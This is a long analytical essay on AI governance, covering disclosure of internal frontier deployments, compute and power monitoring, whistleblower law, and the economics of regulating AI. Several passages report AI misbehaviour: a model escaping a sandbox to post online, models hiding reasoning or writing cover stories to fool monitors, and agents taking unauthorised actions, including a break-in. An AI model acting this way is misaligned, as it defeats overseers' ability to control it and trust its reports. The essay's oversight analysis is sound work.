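No federal law fills these gaps. In April, Axios' *We've been warned* (2026) observed that the federal government required no transparency from AI companies, and claimed that the companies were becoming less transparent as their models became more powerful.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, offers some support for that claim. They score each company on 100 indicators, giving a point for each kind of information it discloses. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed some of the indicators and added new companies, so the fall does not mean that every company disclosed less. Because the index measures openness about a company's main public model, a developer could earn a high score while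 using a stronger model that it had never mentioned.

System cards have the same limit because companies normally publish them with a release, or sometimes later, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview is an exception because it described a model that the public could not use and gave details of Anthropic's internal use of it. In the same period, Anthropic disclosed that its staff estimated the model made them four times as productive on average.

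### What Charnock and colleagues would have companies report

Existing rules do not specify which facts about internal models a company should report. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose 15 questions about a model's capabilities, its uses, its safeguards and the rules that staff must follow. They recommend starting with four that they think would be useful and cheap to answer:

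1. What worrying behaviour does the company monitor, and how does it plan to respond?
2. How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
3. What safeguards apply to the internal models?
4. What share of changes to the system that trains frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

The last question concerns AI R&D automation. If people reviewed 90% of the changes in January and 30% in June, outsiders would learn that models were doing more of the work unsupervised, but not what the changes were. The share would be less informative if reviewers approved most changes without reading them properly, so the question also covers methods.

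The proposal applies to any model that does privileged work, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the company's infrastructure, even if customers can also use it. Charnock and colleagues chose this definition because a public model can do as much damage inside the company as an internal-only one if staff give it access to the weights or the training code.

Companies would report whenever their internal use changed significantly, or every 90 days if that came sooner. The first condition is essential because Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for only six weeks before its partners did, and reporting only every 90 days could have missed the whole period. But each company would have to decide what counts as significant. Charnock and colleagues mention one possible test, which is whether the change undermines the company's previously published argument that its internal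 use is safe.

Disclosure carries risks. A rival that learned how a company divides its computing power could infer that a new model was coming, or could hurry to automate its own research. A description of the monitors could help an attacker, or a misaligned model that read the report, avoid them. Charnock and colleagues also worry that a company that must publish its failings may stop looking for them, and that a company with weak rules may defend them by pointing to a rival's weaker ones.

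Their main answer is to divide each report in two. The public would get a short summary, while regulators or trusted evaluators would get the details through secure channels like those auditors already use. Under this plan, Brill, the hypothetical company that spent eight months repairing its own software with an unannounced flaw-finding model, would have told the regulator about the new ability at the start and sent an update every 90 days. It could have delayed the public summary until it had fixed the flaws. The plan addresses the security objection well, but it protects commercial secrets less well because a regulator's files can also leak, and it does nothing to ease a company's fear of what the regulator might do.

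Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can easily verify such a report without access to the models, but they think companies have only weak incentives to mislead because the published frameworks create a record that could later be used against them. This seems too optimistic. Volkswagen gave regulators false information for years despite the risk of prosecution, and a developer about to overtake its rivals might have even more to gain. The argument is more convincing for ordinary reports, where a company would gain little by lying.

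### Chips, power and buildings

Training leaves physical and commercial traces that a company cannot entirely hide, but outsiders can learn only part of what they want to know from each one.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | How much computing power a company could have | Where the chips are after resale, and what they compute |
| Electricity use | Roughly how many chips are running, and when | Whether they train a model or serve customers |
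| Satellite images | The location, size and construction date of a site | Who uses it, and for what |
| Cloud records | The customer, the number of chips and the hours used | Usually the purpose, and anything run on the developer's own chips |
| Insiders | Capability, purpose and intent | Anything outside their own work, and often proof |

A large training run's power use gives a rough measure of how visible it would be. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. A run at the threshold would need 10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15), or 2.5 × 10^11, seconds on a single chip, which is about 2.9 million chip-days. To finish in 90 days, a company would need about 32,000 chips. If each used 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site would draw about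 45 megawatts, as much as some 37,000 American homes.

An electricity company would notice such a customer, and a satellite could photograph the building and its cooling equipment. But a developer could spread the same run over a year, using about 7,900 chips and 11 megawatts, or divide it between several sites. Newer chips would need less power. The developer could also hide the 90-day run in a 500-megawatt data centre that serves customers. The run would use 9% of the power, and the site would look the same from above with or without it.

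Outsiders have the least evidence of changes that can make an existing model dangerous. Wallace and colleagues assumed that an attacker who wanted to retrain gpt-oss would have at least a million dollars for computing. At $2 per chip per hour, a million dollars pays for about 230 chips for 90 days, which draw about a third of a megawatt. No satellite would distinguish that from an office building's consumption. A regulator watching power lines might therefore find the training run that produced a frontier model but not the work that removed its refusals.

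Outsiders can learn little about capability from knowing that a developer is scaling up. They can infer from Nvidia's announcement about Safe Superintelligence's new hardware that the lab plans much larger experiments, but not what its models can do.

Cloud records are more precise, but the cloud company holds them and owes its customers confidentiality. A government would need legal authority to see them, and would have to compare records from several companies to notice a customer that had split its work across providers. The largest developers are the hardest to follow this way, since some build their own data centres.

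Sometimes the models themselves produce the evidence. Anyone could see the GitHub contest entry from OpenAI's model, but not that the model had escaped from a sandbox to post it. Companies also advertise what unreleased models can do. Axios reported in November 2026 that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased "research" version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Outsiders can learn from such announcements that a strong model exists, but companies choose which abilities to show, and are more likely to show mathematics than hacking.

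### How long a project could stay hidden

Each independent way to discover a project lowers the chance of keeping it secret. In the earlier calculation, 100 people had a 37% chance of keeping a secret for a year and a 61% chance of keeping it for six months. Suppose chip sales, power use and satellite images together had a further 30% chance per year of exposing the project. The chance of secrecy would fall to 0.37 × 0.7, or 26%, over a year and to about 51% over six months.

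These inputs are illustrative, but the result helps explain why physical monitoring works better against long projects. On these numbers, a developer that needed three years would have less than a 2% chance of staying hidden, while one that needed six months would have about an even chance.

The calculation also favors the investigators by assuming that finding a site amounts to finding the project. Dimona's dome was in photographs before officials knew what it was for. The calculation also treats the clues as independent, although a company that takes secrecy seriously will probably both control its staff and disguise its purchases. But one clue can lead investigators to another. A large purchase of chips gives an investigator a reason to examine satellite images, and a puzzling building gives a journalist a reason to call former employees.

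### Legal protection for insiders

Employees can reveal what a model does and why the company built it, which the physical evidence does not show. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. It also forbids developers from using a policy or contract, including a non-disclosure agreement, to prevent such a report.

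If a dispute reaches court, the employee must show that the report probably contributed to a dismissal or other punishment. The developer must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. The court can order the developer to stop the retaliation while the case continues and to pay the legal fees of an employee who wins. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to the person who made a report. They must send the reports to senior managers and directors every quarter, but need not send anyone a report that accuses them personally.

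These protections cover only employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and discovers something alarming may not qualify, and the definition of a covered employee does not mention contractors. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report a violation, but it helps less when a dangerous practice is legal, and much internal use of AI is legal.

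SB 53 protects employees who report to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not those who go to a journalist. The restriction makes sense if a report contains details of a weapon or a way round a monitor, because an official can investigate without publishing them. It also means that the public depends on officials to act. From 2027 the Attorney General must publish yearly totals of employees' reports, without details.

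RAISE has no whistleblower clauses, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). By contrast, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists stronger internal reporting duties among the features that distinguish Illinois's Act.

Even a protected employee can lose money by leaving. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over AI safety, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He argued that he no longer had anything to gain from the company's valuation, which makes his warning more credible. The prospect of losing equity may also discourage colleagues with more shares at stake from doing the same.

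Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade and that some of them are more frightened in private than in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and did not resign, publicly agreed with him, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Both men described what researchers believe about the future, and neither revealed a hidden model or accused the company of lying to a regulator. Doing either would carry a much greater legal risk for an employee.

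### The staff accounts of November 2026

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) gives more specific accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the unreleased models could be released safely. Some wanted the companies to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others wanted them to stop training new ones.

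According to these sources, the most advanced models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Monitors often rely on a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour. Some models had reportedly hidden that reasoning or written a "cover story" to satisfy the monitors. Employees also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back even to its own disadvantage, and had delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to improve security. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes* (2026) adds that OpenAI announced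 on 18 November that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training. OpenAI had also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Neither company had announced that it would stop releasing models.

The accounts are useful evidence that a wide gap existed between internal and public models in late 2026. The sources were numerous and came from two competing companies, and nobody disputes the gap in the replies Mills quotes. The claims about containment also fit incidents OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed. But the sources were anonymous, and Mills names no models and gives no test results, so outsiders cannot check how often a model hid its reasoning or how serious the failures were. Worried people may also be more willing than their unworried colleagues to talk to a reporter.

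The accounts also do not establish covert development. Employees described unreleased models, and the companies had publicised some of those models' results. The employees did not allege that anyone had lied to an official entitled to an answer. If the companies gave California accurate summaries of these risks, they may have done everything SB 53 requires, but the public could not tell whether they had.

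Regulators face an awkward tradeoff when a company decides that a model is too dangerous to sell and keeps it for its own research. Customers are safer, but the transparency report that California requires at deployment never becomes due, so outsiders would have the least information about the models that developers consider most dangerous.

The article prompted calls for action in Congress. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* reports that Representative Greg Casar wanted the public to hear directly from the employees, and that Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to wait until the following year. A hearing could uncover more than a newspaper can, because Congress can compel testimony and take some of it in private.

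Some insiders can speak without anonymity. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of AI development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and employees risk little by signing a letter that their boss has also signed. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI had both paused training after their models took unauthorised actions, and that both were also said to be working on more powerful models.

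### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could avoid several weaknesses of the other evidence. They can see what a model does, which satellite images do not show. They have no shares to lose, unlike employees, and they can ask to see the test behind a conclusion, which readers of a quarterly summary cannot do.

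Earlier cases suggest that outsiders can find real problems when developers give them access to internal systems. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its internal agents, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. METR has also published an assessment of the risks of internal deployment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each of which gave it access to its most capable internal models. This access allowed METR to compare the companies, which is impossible from any single company's report.

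The arrangement still depends on the company's consent. METR can examine the models it is shown, but it would struggle to prove that there are no others, much as the American inspectors at Dimona never found the underground plant. Evaluators may also soften their criticism to keep their access, which the company can end at any time. The promises would be more credible if evaluators could choose what to inspect, keep their access for a fixed period, and report a serious danger to a regulator without asking the company first. Physical evidence could also help, because an evaluator who knows how many chips a company runs can ask it to account for all of them.

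## When an existing capability defeats regulation and when it prompts it

A regulator who learns about a dangerous model from an evaluator or an employee may find that the model has already spread too far, or become too useful, for anyone to restrict it. But a new capability can also alarm people into supporting rules they had previously rejected.

### How an existing capability can block a rule

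Nobody can withdraw a model's weights once they are published. Just Security's April 2026 commentary *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that published a model's weights in January 2025. Governments can still make such a model harder to use. In the August 2026 essay *Locked Down*, Leicht expects American officials to tighten procurement rules and pressure the cloud companies that host open models. Those measures would affect businesses far more than a criminal with a copy on his own computer.

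Users and investors resist losing what they already have. A ban on a product that people use at work every day may anger millions of voters, far more than a ban on one that nobody has tried. Investors can also spend money on politics. In August 2025, AI investors and executives launched a political committee called Leading the Future with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation.

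Governments may also come to depend on a supplier. Just Security argues that the US government depends on Anthropic even though the two are openly at odds. Leicht thinks the dependence is mutual, because the government needs the leading developers to preserve its strategic advantage and a rising stock market, while the developers need its goodwill to keep building. He expects the developers to accept a lot of government control in return. If he is right, dependence makes it harder for a government to shut a developer down, but it doesn't stop the government from giving the developer orders.

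Another obstacle to regulation is the fear that rivals would gain from it. Just Security lists concern about China winning the AI race among the reasons that frontier AI bills have stalled in Congress, along with partisanship and disputes over federal preemption. Legislators can have this fear before anyone has built a capability, but a working model makes it more vivid.

Legislators often exempt what already exists from new laws. They may do this to be fair to people who relied on the old rules, or because a law that disrupts fewer people is easier to pass.

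### Older models under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models started to apply on 2 August 2025. Under Article 111(3), developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into line. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, so it has until the 2027 deadline to make that model comply. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duties started to apply, so the later deadline does not cover that model.

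There are good reasons for the extra time. A developer may not have kept the records of training data that the Act now requires, and businesses that built software on an older model would suffer if it suddenly disappeared. In its guidelines, the European Commission accepts that some developers can't retrain an old model to comply, and lets them explain why instead.

The Act has looser rules for older high-risk systems. If a system is already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply, it is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants could therefore keep selling an old version for years, and would have a reason not to improve it. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must eventually comply.

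Article 111(3) offers little to a developer that keeps its model secret, because a model used only by the developer's staff was probably not on the market before the deadline. The clause could have encouraged companies to launch models early, but OpenAI evidently did not think two extra years to comply justified rushing GPT-5.

### Weighing harm against the cost of reversal

A regulator can compare the harm that a rule would prevent with the cost of imposing it. Let *H* be the harm a capability will do if it proves dangerous, and *p*(*t*) the probability that the regulator assigns to this at time *t*. *C*(*t*) is the cost of reversal at that time, including lost benefits to users, compensation and political damage. The regulator acts when:

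*p*(*t*)*H* > *C*(*t*)

Evidence changes *p*(*t*), while dependence on the capability raises *C*(*t*). The table applies the formula to three invented cases, each with a possible harm of $10 billion. Each cell lists the expected harm, then the cost of reversal, in billions of dollars.

| Invented case | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular product, with evidence building slowly | 1 and 0.5: act | 2 and 1.5: act | 3 and 4: too costly | 4 and 9: too costly |
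| Less popular product, with a serious accident in year 2 | 0.5 and 1: too costly | 0.5 and 1.5: too costly | 6 and 2: act | 6 and 2.5: act |
| Secret model, discovered in year 3 | 0 and 0.2: unaware | 0 and 0.3: unaware | 0 and 0.4: unaware | 4 and 0.5: act |

For the popular product, the probability of harm rises every year, from 10% to 40%. Under the formula, the regulator should act immediately, but suppose the law forbids it to act until the probability reaches 25%. By year 2 the regulator has enough evidence, but it has waited too long, because reversal now costs more than the harm it would prevent.

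For the less popular product, an accident raises the probability from 5% to 60%. A rule that nobody could justify in year 1 is easily worth adopting in year 2, so in this case waiting has made regulation possible.

Secrecy keeps the regulator's estimate of harm at zero, but it also keeps the cost of reversal low because the model has no customers. The danger is that the model spreads before the regulator discovers it. If thieves copied it in year 2 and a rule could then prevent only a tenth of the harm, the benefit in year 3 would fall from $4 billion to $0.4 billion, less than the cost. Stolen or published weights may therefore weaken the case for a rule mainly by reducing what it can achieve, rather than by raising its cost.

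Whether a rule is worthwhile over time depends on whether the expected harm or the cost grows faster. Suppose a rule would prevent twice as much harm as it costs, the expected harm doubles every year, and the cost doubles every six months. The rule will stop being worthwhile after one year.

The formula omits the risk that a regulator who acts now will ban something harmless, a mistake that waiting would have revealed. Economists have modeled the choice between acting now and waiting in more detail.

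### Waiting or testing

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how quickly a society should adopt a powerful technology that might prove disastrous. Each sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. If disaster strikes, a sector that has adopted the new technology may be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none will come.

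A planner in this model lets a sector adopt the new technology once the extra output exceeds the expected loss from a disaster multiplied by the chance that the sector cannot switch back. If every sector could always switch back, the planner would have no reason to delay adoption once the new technology was more productive.

In one example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance of disaster at the start and a 50% chance that a sector will be stuck. Under their formula for learning, the 20% falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster. Adoption in every sector should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth justifies slower adoption here because a more powerful technology does more damage. When the possible damage is small, faster growth justifies faster adoption.

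Companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A regulator can improve on this by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge great uncertainty about the right figures, so the 40 and 60 years are illustrations rather than forecasts. They also assume that people learn about the danger equally quickly however many sectors adopt the technology, so waiting does not slow learning.

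The preprint *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) makes the opposite assumption about learning. In it, a developer can release a model to a limited group of users, and a larger group is more likely to reveal whether the model is harmful. The developer is more optimistic than the public, but the regulator cannot tell by how much. Taxing the damage does not work well, because an optimistic developer expects to pay little. Adjusting the tax for the developer's beliefs would only encourage it to feign pessimism.

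Guerreiro and colleagues find that the regulator should instead limit the number of users in a first stage, then use the results to decide whether to allow a wider release or order the developer to withdraw the model. When a test is needed, its best size, up to a maximum of *κ*, is:

*μ* = *κ*(*α*Λ*N*/*κ*)^(1/(1−*α*))

*N* is the population, *κ* is the number of users that would guarantee an answer, and Λ is the value of the information compared with the cost of the test. *α* is between 0 and 1, and a lower value means a small test is more informative. If *N* is 1 million, *κ* is 100,000 and *α* is 0.5, a regulator with a Λ of 0.05 would choose 6,250 users, while an optimistic developer with a Λ of 0.1 would choose 25,000. The limit prevents the developer from running the larger test, and the regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes.

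This policy works only if the regulator can withdraw the model after the test. If release is irreversible, Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator should allow a model if its expected benefits at least equal its expected harms, and prohibit it otherwise. The two papers therefore disagree less than they seem to, because their recommendations depend on whether adoption can be reversed. Acemoglu and Lensman recommend waiting because some sectors cannot stop using the technology after adopting it, while Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a trial for cases where users are able to stop.

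OpenAI's research preview of ChatGPT shows how a trial can become irreversible. It attracted far more users than a small test would need, and OpenAI was soon selling them subscriptions. Guerreiro and colleagues cite a better example, Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave a few partners access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic wanted to learn about the risks, but it also wanted the partners to repair their software.

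Other economic models support different policies. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) recommends a fixed tax on risky research and a strict limit on experiments, partly because laboratories have little incentive to report their beliefs honestly. Gans, in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that making companies liable for damage works better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. An earlier version of the preprint, by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), found that approval or mandatory testing was not enough, and favoured testing combined with liability. A regulator should therefore be wary of basing a policy on one model.

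### Uber and regulatory entrepreneurship

*Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) defines a regulatory entrepreneur as a company whose business plan relies heavily on getting the law changed. Such a company often starts operating where the law is unclear or unfavourable, and grows quickly in the hope of becoming "too big to ban". If regulators object, it asks its customers to defend it.

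Uber did this in New York in 2015, when Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed limiting its growth. It offered free rides to people who would protest at City Hall. It also added a "de Blasio" button to its app, which showed users a 25-minute wait for a car and directed them to a petition. City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the mayor dropped the plan. Uber had also cut fares so far in some cities that it was in effect paying people to ride, which brought it political supporters as well as customers.

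New York moved against Uber again in August 2018, after traffic had worsened and several taxi drivers had killed themselves. The city council froze most new licences for app-based cars and approved a minimum wage for their drivers. Uber was much larger than in 2015, but the evidence of harm had grown too. The council did not try to ban the company, perhaps because of its size.

Uber's record elsewhere is also mixed:

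- In France, Uber suspended its UberPop service in 2015 after the authorities had prosecuted its executives and fined its drivers.
- In Austin, Texas, voters refused to relax the city's rules in 2016, and Uber left. It returned in 2017 after the state legislature overrode the city.
- In California, Uber and other companies spent about $200 million on a successful ballot measure in 2020 that exempted them from treating their drivers as employees.
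- In Britain, the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber's drivers were workers, with rights to a minimum wage and paid holidays.

Barry and Pollman also mention companies that lost outright, including the music service Napster and the television service Aereo, which both went bankrupt after legal defeats. They concentrate on famous companies, so their account cannot show how often the strategy works. In *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, Collier, Dubal and Carter studied Uber's politics in American cities, state legislatures and courts, and found that it did not fit existing models of regulation. This is another reason to be cautious about applying lessons from Uber to AI.

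There is also a case for letting companies challenge old rules. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) suggests that such challenges can create opportunities for democratic feedback. Customers cannot easily say whether they want a service that the law has kept off the market. The taxi rules that Uber challenged also protected existing taxi owners from competition.

An AI developer could follow Uber's example with a popular chatbot that it sells, but not with a best model that it keeps hidden. Barry and Pollman quote the technology executive Yishan Wong, who advised start-ups that they could often survive breaking a law if people liked the product and the company did nothing "morally egregious", such as killing people. A model that might help someone make a biological weapon would be hard to defend on those terms.

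### Seizing territory before anyone can object

The political scientist Dan Altman found that states seized territory by fait accompli 112 times between 1918 and 2016, and that they used this method far more often than coercion, according to The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory* (2018). His later book draws on 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. Since 1945, states have more often seized a small region and then tried to avoid a war over it, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026).

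A fait accompli works when the seizure is too small to be worth fighting over. A state that misjudges this can start the war it hoped to avoid, and Altman found that many of the wars since 1945 began this way. In slides published by the research company NSI (2018), he argues that a clear warning is not enough to deter one. He often prefers a tripwire, such as the small Allied force in West Berlin during the Cold War, whose presence made a response more likely.

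AI developers could benefit from small steps too, because each new model may add too little danger to justify a confrontation, as OpenAI's team argued about gpt-oss. A legal tripwire, such as a test result that automatically suspends a release, could spare officials from deciding each time whether a small increase in risk is worth a fight. Unlike an army that seizes a valley, though, a company that trains a model takes no territory from the regulator and may have broken no rule.

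### Italy's order against ChatGPT

In March 2023, when ChatGPT was four months old and already popular, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It objected that OpenAI had not properly informed people about its use of their data, had shown no legal basis for collecting so much of it for training, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI then blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy.

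The product already had a powerful defender in Matteo Salvini, Italy's deputy prime minister, who called the order disproportionate. In April the Garante set conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after publishing more information about its use of data, letting people object to the use of their data for training, and adding an age check.

Italy's order is evidence that ChatGPT's popularity did not protect it from regulation. Italy could act within months because it was applying an existing law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Withdrawing ChatGPT was also easy, because OpenAI could block access in one country without deleting anything.

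However, the enforcement that ChatGPT's existence prompted changed the service more than the underlying capability. The Garante did not make OpenAI destroy the model it had already trained, or retrain it without Italians' data, before the service returned.

### How general-purpose models entered the AI Act

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act classified AI systems mainly by intended use, such as recruitment or policing, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT exposed the weakness of this approach, because the same model could write a poem, assess a job applicant or help with fraud.

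EU member states had been discussing general-purpose AI since 2021, so ChatGPT did not give legislators the idea of regulating it. They agreed a position that covered general-purpose AI on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's launch, which was almost certainly too soon for the position to be a response. In June 2023, after ChatGPT had become famous, the European Parliament went further and proposed specific duties for the developers of such models.

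That November, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for the models and preferred codes of conduct. France had a promising developer in Mistral and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha, so there was some reason to fear that binding rules would help foreign rivals. The final agreement in December kept binding rules, with extra duties for models that might pose systemic risks. The law presumes that a model poses such risks if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it.

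On balance, the capability strengthened regulation here. The Act was still under negotiation, so legislators could add a chapter instead of starting a new law. Existing products also affected details such as the two-year transition for older models. If ChatGPT had appeared after the Act was finished, the same concern might have taken years to become law.

### Washington after Claude Mythos Preview

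The US government's response to Mythos Preview is a harder test, because the administration had opposed much regulation of frontier AI. In March 2026 it released a policy framework that aimed to discourage Congress from overseeing frontier development and to override state rules, according to Just Security. When Anthropic announced the model in April, no regulator could have required the company to restrict access.

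Within four months the government was intervening in individual releases. Leicht reports that it stopped Anthropic from giving more organisations access through Project Glasswing and told OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. It also imposed export controls that took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 off the market. Officials accepted the model's release only after rounds of negotiation in which Anthropic had to explain how its filters would block dangerous requests. An executive order in June created a voluntary process for officials to examine frontier models before release.

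Mythos Preview's hacking ability seems to have been an important cause of the change. Leicht also gives partial credit to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, after small banks alarmed him about cybersecurity. White House adviser David Sacks fought the original order, but Leicht thinks he won only a short delay and less time for officials to review each model. The order came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so the break-in cannot explain it.

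The administration restricted a model from a company it relied on, which weakens the argument that dependence on a supplier prevents a government from acting. But no new law governed how officials used the influence they gained over releases. In August the administration also refused to publish its framework for access to frontier models, so companies and the public could not easily predict or challenge its decisions. Leicht worries that control will pass to intelligence agencies and that their secrecy will make mistakes harder to correct.

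Mythos Preview therefore did more to strengthen government control than to advance regulation through public rules. A review before release also does not cover models that a developer keeps for internal use.

### The November 2026 midterms

In one exit poll from November's elections for Congress, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres.

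*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 Democrats to 173 Republicans in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The new members include Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, and William Lawrence, who campaigned against local data centres and for a pause in AI development.

The poll result is hard to interpret because the question combined AI with data centres. Someone worried about an electricity bill may have no opinion on dangerous-capability evaluations. The figure also does not measure how many votes AI changed, and Democrats might have won without the issue. The ballot measures are clearer evidence because voters decided directly on AI's physical infrastructure, but the measures restricted buildings rather than models.

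Data centres show that an existing technology can create opponents as well as users. Someone who uses a free chatbot may still vote against the data centre that runs it. Measures against data centres can also limit the growth of AI without taking an existing product from anyone, so little has to be reversed.

The election increased demand for regulation, but there was still no federal AI law by early December. Republicans and Democrats support several competing bills, and House members from both parties formed an AI safety caucus in November. President Trump can still veto a bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each house. If every member voted and every Democrat were in favour, supporters would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. States may act sooner, because Democrats now hold 30 governorships and took full control of six more states.

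### What a secret capability needs instead of users

In all four AI cases, the public knew the capability existed. A secret capability has no public users to flood a mayor's office with emails, and no customers who would lose a service if a regulator stopped it. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, customers lost only a model they had been expecting. A secret model can therefore defeat regulation only through dependence, speed or irreversibility.

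Dependence on a model can develop among a few powerful people. An intelligence agency that relied on an unreleased model might protect its developer from regulation more effectively than a million ordinary users could, and might do so in private. A developer can also come to depend on its own model, as happened when OpenAI withdrew its long-horizon model and internal work slowed. But a developer's inconvenience is a much weaker argument against a rule than a hospital's or a bank's.

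Fast development can defeat a rule by making the model it restricts obsolete. If a developer uses one model to build the next, the successor may no longer need the first by the time a regulator restricts it a year later. Secrecy also undermines the learning in Acemoglu and Lensman's economic model, where a year without a disaster is good news because people would notice one. If a developer can hide its failures, a year without a known disaster is much weaker evidence of safety.

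**Irreversibility** does not require anyone to support the model. Thieves may copy its weights, or researchers may take what they learned to another company. Secrecy reduces the number of people who could do either, so it can also delay the loss of control. Just Security mentions reports that unauthorised users gained access to Mythos Preview within weeks of its announcement. Those reports concerned access to the model rather than theft of its weights, so Anthropic could still have shut the users out.

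Without these three effects, discovery should make regulation easier. The regulator learns of the danger while few people depend on the model, and support for a strict rule may increase because the company hid it. Giving up the unreleased models that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI described in November 2026 would probably still cause the public little disruption. The disruption to the companies would be greater the longer they wait, because their models are taking on more of the research.

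## Rules that apply before a capability exists

A regulator can restrict a secret model at little cost if it learns of the model early, but a rule that takes effect at release gives the developer no reason to tell it. Legislators who want to act sooner have five main designs to choose from, each with its own starting point:

- **A ban** forbids a kind of model outright, before anyone starts work on it.
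- **A licence to train** makes a company get official permission before a training run.
- **Notice of a training run** makes the company tell officials about a large run but lets it go ahead.
- **Review before internal use** takes place once a model exists and before staff put it to work.
- **Developer-based rules** start when a company passes a certain size or level of spending, whatever it is building at the time.

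Officials who ban or license training have to judge a model that does not exist yet. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that dangerous properties will probably emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. A licensing office would therefore have to judge mainly the company, including its security, test plans and record.

The pending Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act raises a similar problem. If a ban defines superintelligence by what a model can do, nobody knows that a model is illegal until someone has trained and tested it. A limit on computing power is easier to check in advance, but it may also stop harmless projects.

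### Counting operations or counting money

Notice of training is the only one of these designs that the United States has tried nationally for frontier models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies training such a model, or planning to, had to report on the training, the security of the weights and the results of their safety tests. They had to report even on models that only their own staff would use. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

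Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that training compute is a good trigger for regulation. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations. OpenAI then released o1, which got much of its ability from reinforcement learning and from the time it spent on each answer. The bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

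Training compute is also hard to define. A company may restart a failed run from a saved copy, or use one model to generate training data for another, and legislators have to decide whether those operations count. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask what happens if a regulated model discovers a better design and the company uses it to train a new model below the threshold. A company might also plan its runs to stay just below the threshold.

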